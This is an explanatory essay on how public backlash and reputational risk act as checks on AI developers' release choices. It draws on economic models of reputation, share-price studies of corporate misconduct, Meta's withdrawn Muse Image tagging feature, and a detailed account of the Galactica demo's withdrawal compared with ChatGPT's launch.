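# Public backlash and reputational risk as checks on AI developers' release choices

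## Ways of releasing a model and the forms public pressure takes

Companies that develop artificial intelligence models mostly decide for themselves whether to release them, to whom, and in what form, though some laws now bear on the decision. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and a California law, SB 53, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and incident reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to assess in detail how such rules affect actual risk. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, says the decision to let anyone download a model rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards to guide it.

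Fear of public anger is one of the few outside pressures on a developer's judgment about releasing a model. Backlash, meaning public condemnation of a release by users, researchers, journalists or politicians, can make a developer lose customers, staff and political goodwill. How much backlash can achieve depends partly on how much of the release the developer is still technically able to take back.

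### What a developer can take back

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file that people can copy. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta published in 2024, take up about 405 gigabytes in a compact format, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Hardware is an obstacle for a model this large. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for Llama 3.1 405B at eight data-centre chips costing at least $200,000. However, people can also rent such machines, and some smaller models run on a personal computer.

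Developers can share a model in many ways without releasing its weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels of access. Four options are enough to show which release decisions a developer can and cannot undo: internal use, gated release, hosted release and open-weight release.

A model in internal use stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can retrain, restrict or delete it without telling anyone outside. Google at first kept its image generator Imagen internal but announced it publicly. When a company does this, outsiders see only the examples it picks, as Solaiman points out, so they have little to test or condemn. Only a theft or leak of the weights would be irreversible.

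Under a gated release, the developer gives access or weights only to applicants it approves. It can cut off users who run the model on its computers, but once users have downloaded the weights, it has to rely on their promise not to share them. Solaiman judged gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share things within their own circles, but allowed that it still creates some barrier. In 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a language model Meta had offered to approved researchers, leaked.

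In a hosted release, the model runs on the developer's computers and the public reaches it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. ChatGPT works this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says the developer can still monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A new filter or a withdrawal affects every user at once. In 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, within three days of launching it. The developer cannot take back output that people have already saved, such as text, pictures or code.

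In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and loses all of those controls over every downloaded copy. It can post a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove the files, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* hinders many casual wrongdoers but does not stop a determined one who can find or has kept a copy. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses but will not see most violations.

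The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is included in the released weights, but it is easy to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed it. One skilled person can do this and repost the modified model for people with no technical skill. According to CFG, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of such "uncensored" versions.

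Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, speakers of neglected languages can adapt it, and control of the technology spreads beyond a few companies. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights, and they rate these benefits as substantial. They also note that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

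Some developers respond to the asymmetry by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. In August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights last. Staging lets critics examine a model while the developer can still act on what they find. It fails if the weights leak early, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did in 2022, 12 days after hosted access began.

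### From a failure to a response

Public pressure works through a series of steps, and it fails if any of them is missing. A model fails, or does something that people regard as a failure. Someone notices and traces the failure to a particular developer. So many people, or such influential people, condemn it that the developer expects to be harmed. The developer then changes this release or the next one.

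In July 2026, Meta released an AI feature, drew public criticism and withdrew the feature within four days. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI chatbot, with a feature that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a picture. Account holders got no notice when this happened and had to opt out if they objected, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first, and on 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Meta first responded that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. On 10 July it dropped the feature and conceded that it had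 "missed the mark", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

The case was about as favourable to public pressure as any could be. The feature carried Meta's name, so nobody had to trace it to the company. The people whose faces Meta had made available were its own users, they needed no expertise to see what was wrong, and Meta probably lost little by dropping one feature. Even so, the reversal was partial, because Meta kept the model and, as the trade site PPC Land reported, was preparing it for advertisers. Meta did not say how many images people had already made.

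Public pressure works differently when a developer releases a model's weights. Outsiders may notice flaws more easily because they can test the model however they like, but tracing misuse becomes harder. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are out, the developer cannot observe how people use the model or attribute a given misuse to its source, and that users can strip out watermarks, the hidden signals that identify machine-made content. The victim of a fraud or a faked photograph may never learn which model produced it, and in that case no developer takes the blame. If people do identify the model, the developer can change its future releases but not the copies already in circulation.

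### Who applies the pressure

The people best placed to penalize a developer are those who deal with it and can change the terms or leave. Users can cancel a subscription or switch to a rival, and business partners can do the same with larger contracts. Employees can protest, refuse an assignment or quit. Investors have the most formal powers. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* mentions that they can voice concerns to managers, vote on shareholder resolutions, replace the board, sell shares and sue.

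Researchers and journalists have less to withhold from a developer. Researchers can refuse to collaborate with a company or vouch for its model, but they contribute more by finding faults and explaining why they matter. Journalists report those findings to people who have more to withhold. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) describes how the media can channel workers' influence, add to public pressure and prompt governments to act. It gives the example of Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, which Google left in 2018 after press coverage and protests by its own workers. It also cites the 2020 decisions by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to stop providing facial recognition to police, after pressure from nonprofit groups, the public and governments. These examples concern who might use a technology rather than how to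 release a model. In each case several groups applied pressure at once, so it is hard to tell which of them was decisive.

Politicians can withhold government contracts and goodwill, and they can threaten new legislation. Third parties, meaning people harmed by a company they have no dealings with, have nothing to withhold. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake image made with a model they have never used has no subscription to cancel. Third parties need customers, employees or legislators to take up their complaints.

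### Reversal, revision and deterrence

People who say a backlash worked may mean any of three effects, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Reversal means the developer withdraws or alters the release that drew the complaint, as Meta did with its tagging feature. It is the easiest effect to observe and is common in hosted products. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted one day. A developer can reverse a release only while it controls access to it.

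Revision means that the developer changes its next release. SAG-AFTRA had asked for a "clear and conspicuous opt-in", and Meta's next such feature would be an example of revision if it were built on those terms. A developer that cannot recall any copies of its last model can still host or gate the next one, or filter dangerous material out of the training data. Revision is also harder to prove, because products change between versions for many reasons and companies seldom say which complaint prompted a change.

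Deterrence happens before any failure, when a developer expects condemnation and cancels, delays or narrows a release. It is the hardest form of pressure to detect, because the release schedule looks the same whether or not the developer feared for its reputation. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 citing dual-use risks, meaning that abilities useful to defenders also serve attackers, and OpenAI said it was cautious with GPT-2 because of possible harmful applications. Either company may also have worried about its reputation.

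Public pressure can affect open-weight releases mainly through deterrence. Complaints cannot bring a model back once its weights are published, so pressure can affect that model only before publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same conclusion about precautions in general, which matter more before a release when the developer cannot correct mistakes afterward. Even a long list of features that companies have withdrawn is therefore weak evidence about whether reputational risk restrains irreversible releases.

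### Reputation and the law

A court or regulator has to establish that someone broke a law before it can compel payment or obedience, but people can stop using a chatbot without proving anything. Reputational damage can therefore come faster than legal penalties, and it can follow conduct that no statute forbids. It is also more erratic, because the amount of anger need not match the amount of harm. Economists count as a reputational penalty only the business a company loses because others trust it less, not fines, damages or the cost of repairs.

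In practice, public and legal pressure often arrive together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reputational, legal and commercial constraints as reasons leading companies now have to deploy their models safely, and notes that a thief who stole the weights would face none of them. Stan described that summer's withdrawals alongside an EU rule on labelling AI content that was due to apply on 2 August. A company that retreated that week could have been responding to public pressure, the rule, or both.

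A letter from a legislator puts public pressure on a company without the force of law. When two US senators wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, Meta faced no fine and could have sent only a short, polite reply. But such a letter is public condemnation from people who can hold hearings and draft statutes, so a company has to treat it as both bad press and a warning of future regulation.

It is unclear whether public pressure can prevent catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or lasting damage to a society, or only embarrassing failures. Anyone could see what was objectionable about Meta's tagging feature, but few people can tell by looking at a model whether it would help someone build a biological weapon, so the first failure the public notices might be the catastrophe itself. Reversing or revising the release would then come too late for the victims. Fear of blame could protect people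 only if it deterred developers beforehand, and no developer has yet experienced this kind of disaster.

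## When misconduct costs a company its reputation

Fear of blame can deter a company only if blame would hurt it. Economists who studied why companies keep promises that no court enforces concluded that a company has reason to behave well when the people it might harm are also people whose business it wants to keep. This helps explain why companies that cheat their customers lose so much when the news comes out, while polluters lose little beyond their fines and clean-up bills.

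### Why companies keep promises

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered a company selling a product whose quality buyers can judge only after using it. The company can charge for high quality but deliver the cheapest version it can get away with. They assumed that no court would punish this and that managers did not value honesty for its own sake, so only the prospect of losing customers could keep the company honest.

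They compared the value of two strategies. An honest company earns a modest profit in every period. A cheating company earns a larger profit once, after which buyers refuse to trust it again. Because future money is worth less than money today, Klein and Leffler discounted both at an interest rate r. If H is the honest profit per period and C is the profit from one period of cheating, the company stays honest as long as

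H / r > C / (1 + r)

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the profit of an honest period.

In this model, buyers share information perfectly, so a company that cheats one of them loses them all. Klein and Leffler found that even this does not guarantee honesty. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, H is zero and the company has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can check for themselves. High quality reaches the market only if it sells at a premium, which gives the seller future profit to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who in 1776 explained the high wages of goldsmiths by the trust that customers had to place in them.

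A company also has more to lose if it has spent money on assets that would be worthless under another name, such as a heavily advertised brand. Klein and Leffler therefore treated advertising as a sign that a company will probably keep its promises. A developer that gives away its model weights earns no premium on them, so by the same logic a bad release can hurt it only in other ways, such as by reducing sales of its paid services, putting off investors or making it harder to recruit.

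Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be. The answer depends on the difference between c(q), the cost of making a product of quality q, and c(q₀), the cost of making the worst product that anyone can sell. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the formula as

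price = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that a good product costs $100 to make, the worst version costs $60, and r is 5%. The price has to be $102. An honest seller then makes $2 per period, which is worth $42 today if it continues forever. A seller who charges $102 once for the $60 version and leaves the market also makes $42. At any lower price, cheating would be more profitable.

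The premium has to be larger when buyers purchase rarely, notice poor quality late or change their opinion of a seller slowly. It also has to be larger when a fault is hard to detect even after purchase, as in Shapiro's example of safety features. If buyers have a probability γ of failing to observe the true quality in any period, r / (1 − γ) replaces r in the formula. With γ at 0.9, the premium in the example rises from $2 to $20. Buyers notice at once if an AI chatbot is slow or rude, but they may use it for years without learning how it answers someone who wants to make a poison.

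Legal standards can make reputation more effective. If the law bans every version that costs less than $80 to make, a seller has less to gain by cutting quality, and the premium needed to keep it honest falls from $2 to $1. But Shapiro points out that some people would have liked to buy the cheaper versions.

### Applying the condition to a release

A developer about to release a model faces a similar comparison, except that it is usually taking a risk rather than planning to cheat. Four quantities matter:

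- p is the chance that the release fails in a way people would condemn.
- v is the chance that someone notices the failure and traces it to the developer.
- L is the value of the business the developer would then lose, now and later.
- B is what it gains by releasing now instead of holding back.

If reputation is all the developer cares about besides profit, it holds back when

p × v × L > B

The figures in this example are invented. A developer thinks its model has a 50% chance of failing badly (p = 0.5) and that, if it does, the developer has a 90% chance of being blamed (v = 0.9). The blame would cost it $200 million in lost business, and releasing now would earn it $50 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × $200 million, or $90 million, which exceeds the $50 million gain, so the developer does not release the model now.

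Now suppose that outsiders would have trouble tracing the failure, as they often do when criminals misuse a model whose weights anyone can download. If v falls to 0.2, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the developer releases the model, even though it is just as likely to fail. With the other figures fixed, the developer releases the model whenever v is below 0.5.

A low v also weakens the incentive to make the model safer. Suppose further testing and repair would cut the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.1. When v is 0.9, the developer would not release the model without this work but could expect a profit of $32 million with it, so it would pay up to that amount for the work. When v is 0.2, the developer would release the model anyway, and the work would reduce its expected losses by only $16 million.

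In this formula, injury to people matters only to the extent that it leads someone to take business away from the developer. If a failure seriously harms a thousand people but the company loses no business, L is zero. L can be large for a ridiculous answer that hurts nobody if it convinces customers that the product is unreliable.

In practice, developers have to guess all four numbers, and an eager developer may underestimate p. A cautious board may hold back even when the expected loss is smaller than the gain. Some managers also care about not hurting people, a motive that Klein and Leffler deliberately assumed to be absent. The formula estimates how much reputation could restrain a developer without conscience or the law.

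### Measuring lost trust

Nobody can observe L directly, because it consists largely of sales that never happen. Economists usually infer it from share prices. When news of misconduct breaks, they compare the change in the company's share price with the change they would expect given the movement of the whole market. The difference, called an abnormal return, reflects what investors think the news will cost the company in total. Economists then subtract the costs they can attribute to other causes, such as fines, and treat the remainder as lost reputation.

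*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates how much damage to reputation contributed to the losses of companies that had falsified their accounts. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when the press reported the misconduct. The paper attributes 24.5% of that loss to the correction of share prices that the false figures had inflated, 8.8% to expected legal penalties, and the remaining 66.6% to reputation. It defines the reputational loss as the fall in the value of future cash flows because investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with the company.

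For a company worth $1 billion, these averages would mean a total loss of $380 million. About $93 million of that would come from the correction, $33 million from fines and settlements, and $253 million from lost reputation, which is more than seven times the amount from fines and settlements.

The method's weakness is that it measures reputational loss as whatever is left over. If economists underestimate the fines that investors expect, they count the difference as lost reputation. The method also requires a share price, so it cannot measure losses at privately held developers.

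Other kinds of cheating show the same pattern. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) cites earlier work by Karpoff and Lott in which lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty for private frauds. It also cites studies that found reputational penalties after product recalls, false advertising and lawsuits for punitive damages. One of its examples is Beech-Nut, which lost money after people discovered that its apple juice for infants was coloured sugar water.

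### Why polluters lose so little

Companies do not seem to lose much trust when they pollute, even though pollution can do serious harm. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, examined 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. They measured each company's abnormal stock return over two days around the first press report, and compared the losses with the legal penalties where they could find them, including fines in 148 cases.

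Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the study, reports that the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.69% after a first report of allegations and 1.58% after an announcement of formal charges. But the companies also faced large legal costs. Where the researchers had data, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million, in 2000 dollars. These legal costs averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, compared with an average loss in share value of 0.62%. Shareholders lost less than the legal costs, perhaps because they had expected some of those costs before the news broke.

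When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, legal costs left about 20.5% of the loss in share value unexplained. This remainder may reflect a reputational penalty, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The losses also rose and fell with the size of the eventual fine or damage award, but showed no relationship with the type of harm, which one would expect to matter if public anger had been driving share prices.

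The cases came from a single newspaper, so they were probably more newsworthy than the average violation. This arguably strengthens the result, because a reputational penalty should be easiest to find in prominent cases. The sample's age is a more serious problem. As Mirova points out, it ends before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, either of which might have made polluters' reputations easier to damage.

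Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis and confirmed its results. They then applied the same method to more recent violations and found that share prices fell by less than they had after the earlier ones. Reputational penalties were still insignificant on average.

Karpoff, Lott and Rankine suggested why in 1999, in a forerunner of the study that covered 283 violations. A company that defrauds its customers harms the people who decide whether to buy from it again, while a polluter mostly harms third parties. In their example, an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and injures fishermen downstream. The fishermen do not buy electroplating, so they have no purchases to withhold. The company's customers could withhold theirs, but the dumping does not lower the quality of the metal they receive.

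On this account, how much a company loses from misconduct depends on whether the victims are counterparties, the people who deal with the company and can leave. Fraud harms counterparties, so the company bears much of the cost through lost business. When the victims are strangers, the company bears the cost only if the law makes it pay or if its counterparties take offence on the victims' behalf.

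Counterparties do sometimes take offence at a company's misconduct. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine list several ways this could happen: customers might boycott a polluter, employees and suppliers might demand better terms, and a waste company with a bad record might have to pay more to find a site for a new incinerator. Customers might also decide that a company that falsifies its pollution records is cutting corners on its products. These expectations are all reasonable, but the studies of share prices suggest that their combined effect on the average polluter is small.

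Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, offers some evidence on the other side. From 1980 to 2009, US public companies' share prices fell after news of environmentally irresponsible behaviour and rose after news of responsible behaviour. The falls are compatible with the pollution studies, since investors could have been anticipating fines. The rises are harder to explain that way and suggest that investors saw some commercial value in a good environmental record, although they do not show that a bad one drives customers away.

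Individual scandals do not always fit the rule either. Volkswagen's shares fell sharply when the public learned that it had evaded emissions rules. General Motors' shares reacted much less at first to news of a faulty ignition switch that killed over 100 people, even though the company had sold the victims their cars. The comparison does not refute the rule, because Volkswagen had deceived its buyers as well as polluted the air, and investors may have expected heavier fines, but it does show that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how markets will react.

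### AI harms to customers and to strangers

The same distinction can be applied to AI, but pollution is only an analogy, and share-price studies of AI incidents are a more direct test.

| Harm | Who suffers it | What they can withhold from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a subscriber dangerously wrong medical advice | A customer | The subscription |
| A hosted service leaks its users' conversations | Customers | Subscriptions and business contracts |
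| A company's customer-service bot insults the people it is meant to help | The company that bought the model, and its own customers | The contract |
| Someone makes a fake nude picture of a classmate | Usually a stranger | Usually nothing |
| A gang uses a model to write fraudulent messages | Strangers | Nothing |
| An attacker uses a model to help make a biological weapon | Mostly strangers | Nothing |

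Customers are mostly harmed when the model does something they did not want, while strangers are mostly harmed by misuse, when the model does what its user asked. Reputation is therefore a weaker check on misuse than on pollution. The electroplater's customers were indifferent to the dumping, but a developer that refuses to make fake pictures may lose the customers who want them.

The same failure can belong to either category, depending on whom it harms. If Meta's tagging feature had used photographs of people with no Instagram account, the intrusion would have been at least as bad, but those people would have had no relationship with Meta to end.

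AI developers might suffer more than polluters for harming strangers. A very popular chatbot has so many users that any large group of victims will include some of them. Developers also depend on skilled researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, and employees sometimes act on behalf of people they will never meet, as Google's did over Project Maven. If a developer hid dangerous test results, its business customers might also suspect it of hiding other things.

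However, each of these routes depends on a condition that harm to customers does not require. Victims who are also users have to learn which model was involved. Employees have to care enough to risk their jobs, and business customers have to connect a stranger's injury to the product they are buying. If these things do not happen, L stays small however serious the harm is.

### When developers sell to other companies

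Many people use AI models through products that other companies build on them. If a travel agency's chatbot misleads a traveller, the traveller will probably blame the agency, whose name is on the website, and may never learn who trained the model. The agency is the developer's customer, so the developer can still lose business, but only indirectly.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one provider trains a language model and sells access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more data for safety training, and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much to spend on making their own versions safer, then compete for consumers. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the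 provider nothing directly, since it does not fully control how firms train and deploy the model.

The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. But it has to bargain over that fee, so it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that $10 million of extra safety work would save ten firms $1.5 million each, or $15 million in total. If the provider can capture only half the savings through its fees, it receives $7.5 million and does not do the work. The firms would be better off paying for it jointly, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry's profits or for market welfare, which is the sum of those profits and consumers' benefits.

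Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each has a private reason to spend on safety. For the industry as a whole, much of this spending only moves customers between firms.

The two kinds of investment partly replace each other. Each firm has a preferred overall level of safety and makes up whatever the provider has left undone. In Tsoy's notation, a firm invests

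k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where k_m is its preferred level, n is the provider's investment, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the provider's general safety data carry over to the firm's particular task. More work by the provider leads the firms to do less, but it never lowers the total. If there are enough firms to share the benefit, the provider may even do so much that they do nothing themselves.

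Competition does not necessarily make AI products safe enough. Tsoy judges firms' spending on safety by what is best for industry profit, and even the main measure of market welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. A firm can therefore spend more than is best for industry profit but less than is best for the people its product might injure. Stronger competition can also reduce total investment, because it leaves firms with less profit to protect. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety does not reduce investment and can raise it, although a very strict minimum might drive the provider out of the market or discourage firms from using the model.

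These results come from equations and have not yet been compared with what companies actually spend. The model assumes that firms are alike, and Tsoy leaves open-weight providers to future work. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably less frequent as developers add safety data. It expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

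## Galactica, a public demo withdrawn within days

Meta's withdrawal of its Galactica demo in November 2022 is the clearest example of backlash reversing a release. Meta released the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, on a Tuesday. Scientists condemned its output, and Meta took the demo down by Thursday, though the model remained available. Two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and never withdrew it, although it also produced false information.

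### What Meta promised

Meta built Galactica with Papers with Code, a website it owned that links machine-learning papers to their code. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Galactica* how they trained it on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with encyclopedias, chemical compounds and protein sequences. They argued that researchers could no longer keep up with the literature and that search engines only pointed them to more of it. They proposed that a language model could store the knowledge itself and write literature reviews, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles on request. They expected such models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

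Some of Galactica's test results were impressive for the time. It scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions to measure whether a model answers truthfully, the largest Galactica model got 26% right. That beat the two rival models in the comparison, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that it was still low. They also warned that language models can hallucinate, or state made-up things as fact.

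The publicity at the 15 November launch was less cautious. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that anyone could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (reproduced from press coverage in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, 2022). But the demo page carried four disclaimers about hallucination, according to Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author (quoted in Willison, 2023).

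### What testers found

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. He wrote that every answer was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* describes generated articles that cited nonexistent papers, some attributed to real researchers. Galactica also wrote an encyclopedia entry about Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of language models, who judged 85% of it false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). When two academics tested the demo on their own fields for The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, it used the right jargon but mixed up the details of related algorithms.

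A reader needed expertise to catch mistakes like these, but other output was obviously absurd. The AI Incident Database's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) records that one user got a wiki entry about a fictional paper on "the benefits of eating crushed glass".

Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that Galactica also returned nothing for the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", a serious fault in a tool for searching the scientific literature. The cause was probably an automatic filter. Taylor later told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had blocked certain words to prevent offensive output, and that blocking harmless uses of them had caused its own backlash.

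Taylor also blamed some of the false citations on the team's decision to raise the model's temperature for the demo, which made it choose words more randomly. This improved the prose but made the references less accurate. If Taylor is right, the team's own choice gave the public a worse version of the feature that mattered most to scientists.

### The withdrawal

The demo opened on Tuesday 15 November, and Meta took it down early on Thursday 17 November. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that Meta withdrew it after two days, while VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) gives three. Both counts fit, because the demo ran for about two days and on three calendar dates.

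Meta announced the decision through the Papers with Code Twitter account, and *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) gives the full wording. Meta thanked people for their feedback, wrote that it had "paused the demo for now" and added that its "models are available for researchers who want to learn more about the work". LeCun was less gracious, tweeting the same day that "it's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and asking, "Happy?"

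Microsoft had a similar experience in March 2016 with Tay, an experimental chatbot. It launched Tay on a Wednesday and soon took it offline after the chatbot posted offensive tweets. By Friday, the company's head of research had said Microsoft was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

### What stayed available

Meta released Galactica both as a hosted demo and as open weights, and withdrew only the demo. The Conversation reported soon afterwards that anyone could still use the model's code. In 2024, *SciDFM*, a paper about a newer science model, used two sizes of Galactica for comparison, and Lambert remarked that people could still run their own demos.

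The backlash ended easy public access to Galactica and the daily stream of embarrassing screenshots. That probably stopped much of the casual misuse, but not anyone determined to mass-produce fake papers.

According to Naik (2024), in *Who killed Galactica*, Black wrote in 2024 that keeping the weights available without the website was "a good decision" because people would then see Galactica as a research prototype and not a Meta product. He had objected as much to the way Meta presented the model as to the model's existence.

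### Who decided, and why

Meta's staff have given several explanations for the withdrawal. LeCun said in January 2023 that the Galactica team had made the decision alone, without interference from management or the public relations department, to protect its members' mental health (The Decoder, *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*). Thomas Scialom, a member of the team, attributed the withdrawal to "all the noise" on Twitter (Super Data Science Podcast, *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM*, 2023). Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the aim was to keep the demo from misleading people.

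These three accounts are compatible, since a team can be both miserable and worried about its users. Taylor's account is harder to reconcile with them, because he told Lambert in 2024 that he was not sure he was allowed to discuss the true reasons, and that they would astonish people.

If LeCun was right, the Galactica demo came down because about eight overworked people wanted the abuse to stop. Economists describe reputational penalties in terms of lost sales, but the demo was free, so there were no sales to lose. A large product team with a marketing budget and paying users might have kept it online despite the abuse.

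The prospect of criticism also did not deter the launch. In remarks that Willison quotes, Taylor said the team was "aware of what potential criticisms would be" but was overstretched and lost sight of the obvious. He told Lambert that they had expected the Meta name to make things worse. They went ahead because they wanted to be first and a demo would quickly show them what scientists ask a language model.

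### Whether the reaction was fair

Critics feared that Galactica would damage the scientific record. The Conversation pointed out that peer reviewers were already short of time and said Galactica would make fraudulent papers easier to produce. Black expected its text to slip into real submissions, after which researchers would be cited for papers they had never written and later papers would copy the errors. He did not think a warning on the website would help, because the text would circulate without it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea, arguing that language models have information only about how words are distributed in their training data and so have no access to truth.

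LeCun answered that Galactica was a demo and that it would help scientists write as driver assistance helps people drive, without replacing them. He also pointed out that the widespread misuse people had predicted for earlier language models had mostly not happened. In 2024, with ChatGPT in wide use, he argued that scientific publishing had not been harmed and had perhaps benefited.

Nobody could have documented harm to science in two days, so the critics were predicting it. LeCun was right that the reaction went beyond the evidence. His later argument is weaker, because scientific publishing could survive and still be harmed, and Naik's account of the exchange includes no measurements. Invented citations did cause trouble elsewhere. By September 2023, lawyers relying on a chatbot had cited non-existent cases to a judge, as the host of the Super Data Science Podcast mentioned to Scialom.

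Ng admired the research and asked people to be less vicious towards the researchers, but he also saw a "risk of large-scale fakery" and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened. He suggested trials with limited access. That seems the most sensible of the positions, though it would have been slower than the Meta team wanted.

### Why ChatGPT stayed online

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta withdrew the Galactica demo. OpenAI warned in its announcement that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Early testers found that it wrote more fluently than its predecessors but shared their weaknesses, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months and 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to LIMSWiki.

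Accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference. LeCun said Galactica made up less than ChatGPT, and Pineau said it hallucinated less than other models. Both were defending their employer's work, and neither gave figures comparing it with ChatGPT, but nobody disputed that ChatGPT also invented facts.

Both demos also carried warnings, so disclaimers alone cannot explain their different outcomes. But OpenAI's warnings were consistent with what it was offering. According to an article carried by The Hustle, the chat page listed the system's limitations and described the launch as a way to gather feedback and make the system safer. Galactica's demo carried warnings but also offered to write whole papers with references. Scialom and Pineau, both of Meta, later accepted this criticism. Scialom said that the webpage had overclaimed "a bit", and Pineau that the gap between expectations and the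 research was too big. This mismatch is the best-supported explanation, because the critics and the developer agree on it.

The audience probably mattered too. Meta invited scientists, who check references and consider inventing one serious misconduct, while OpenAI invited everyone to ask for anything, including jokes and poems, which contain few facts to get wrong. The two audiences overlapped, though. Taylor complained that journalists had tested Galactica on subjects outside science, and many experts tested ChatGPT.

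ChatGPT was also easier to use. Galactica was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. According to Lambert, it would write a good poem about a sad goldfish only if the user phrased the request as a document heading. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human rankings of its answers and given it a simple chat window. Scialom believed similar training would have made Galactica work well. Taylor doubted that a better model would have saved Galactica, but he thought the chat format explained much of ChatGPT's success.

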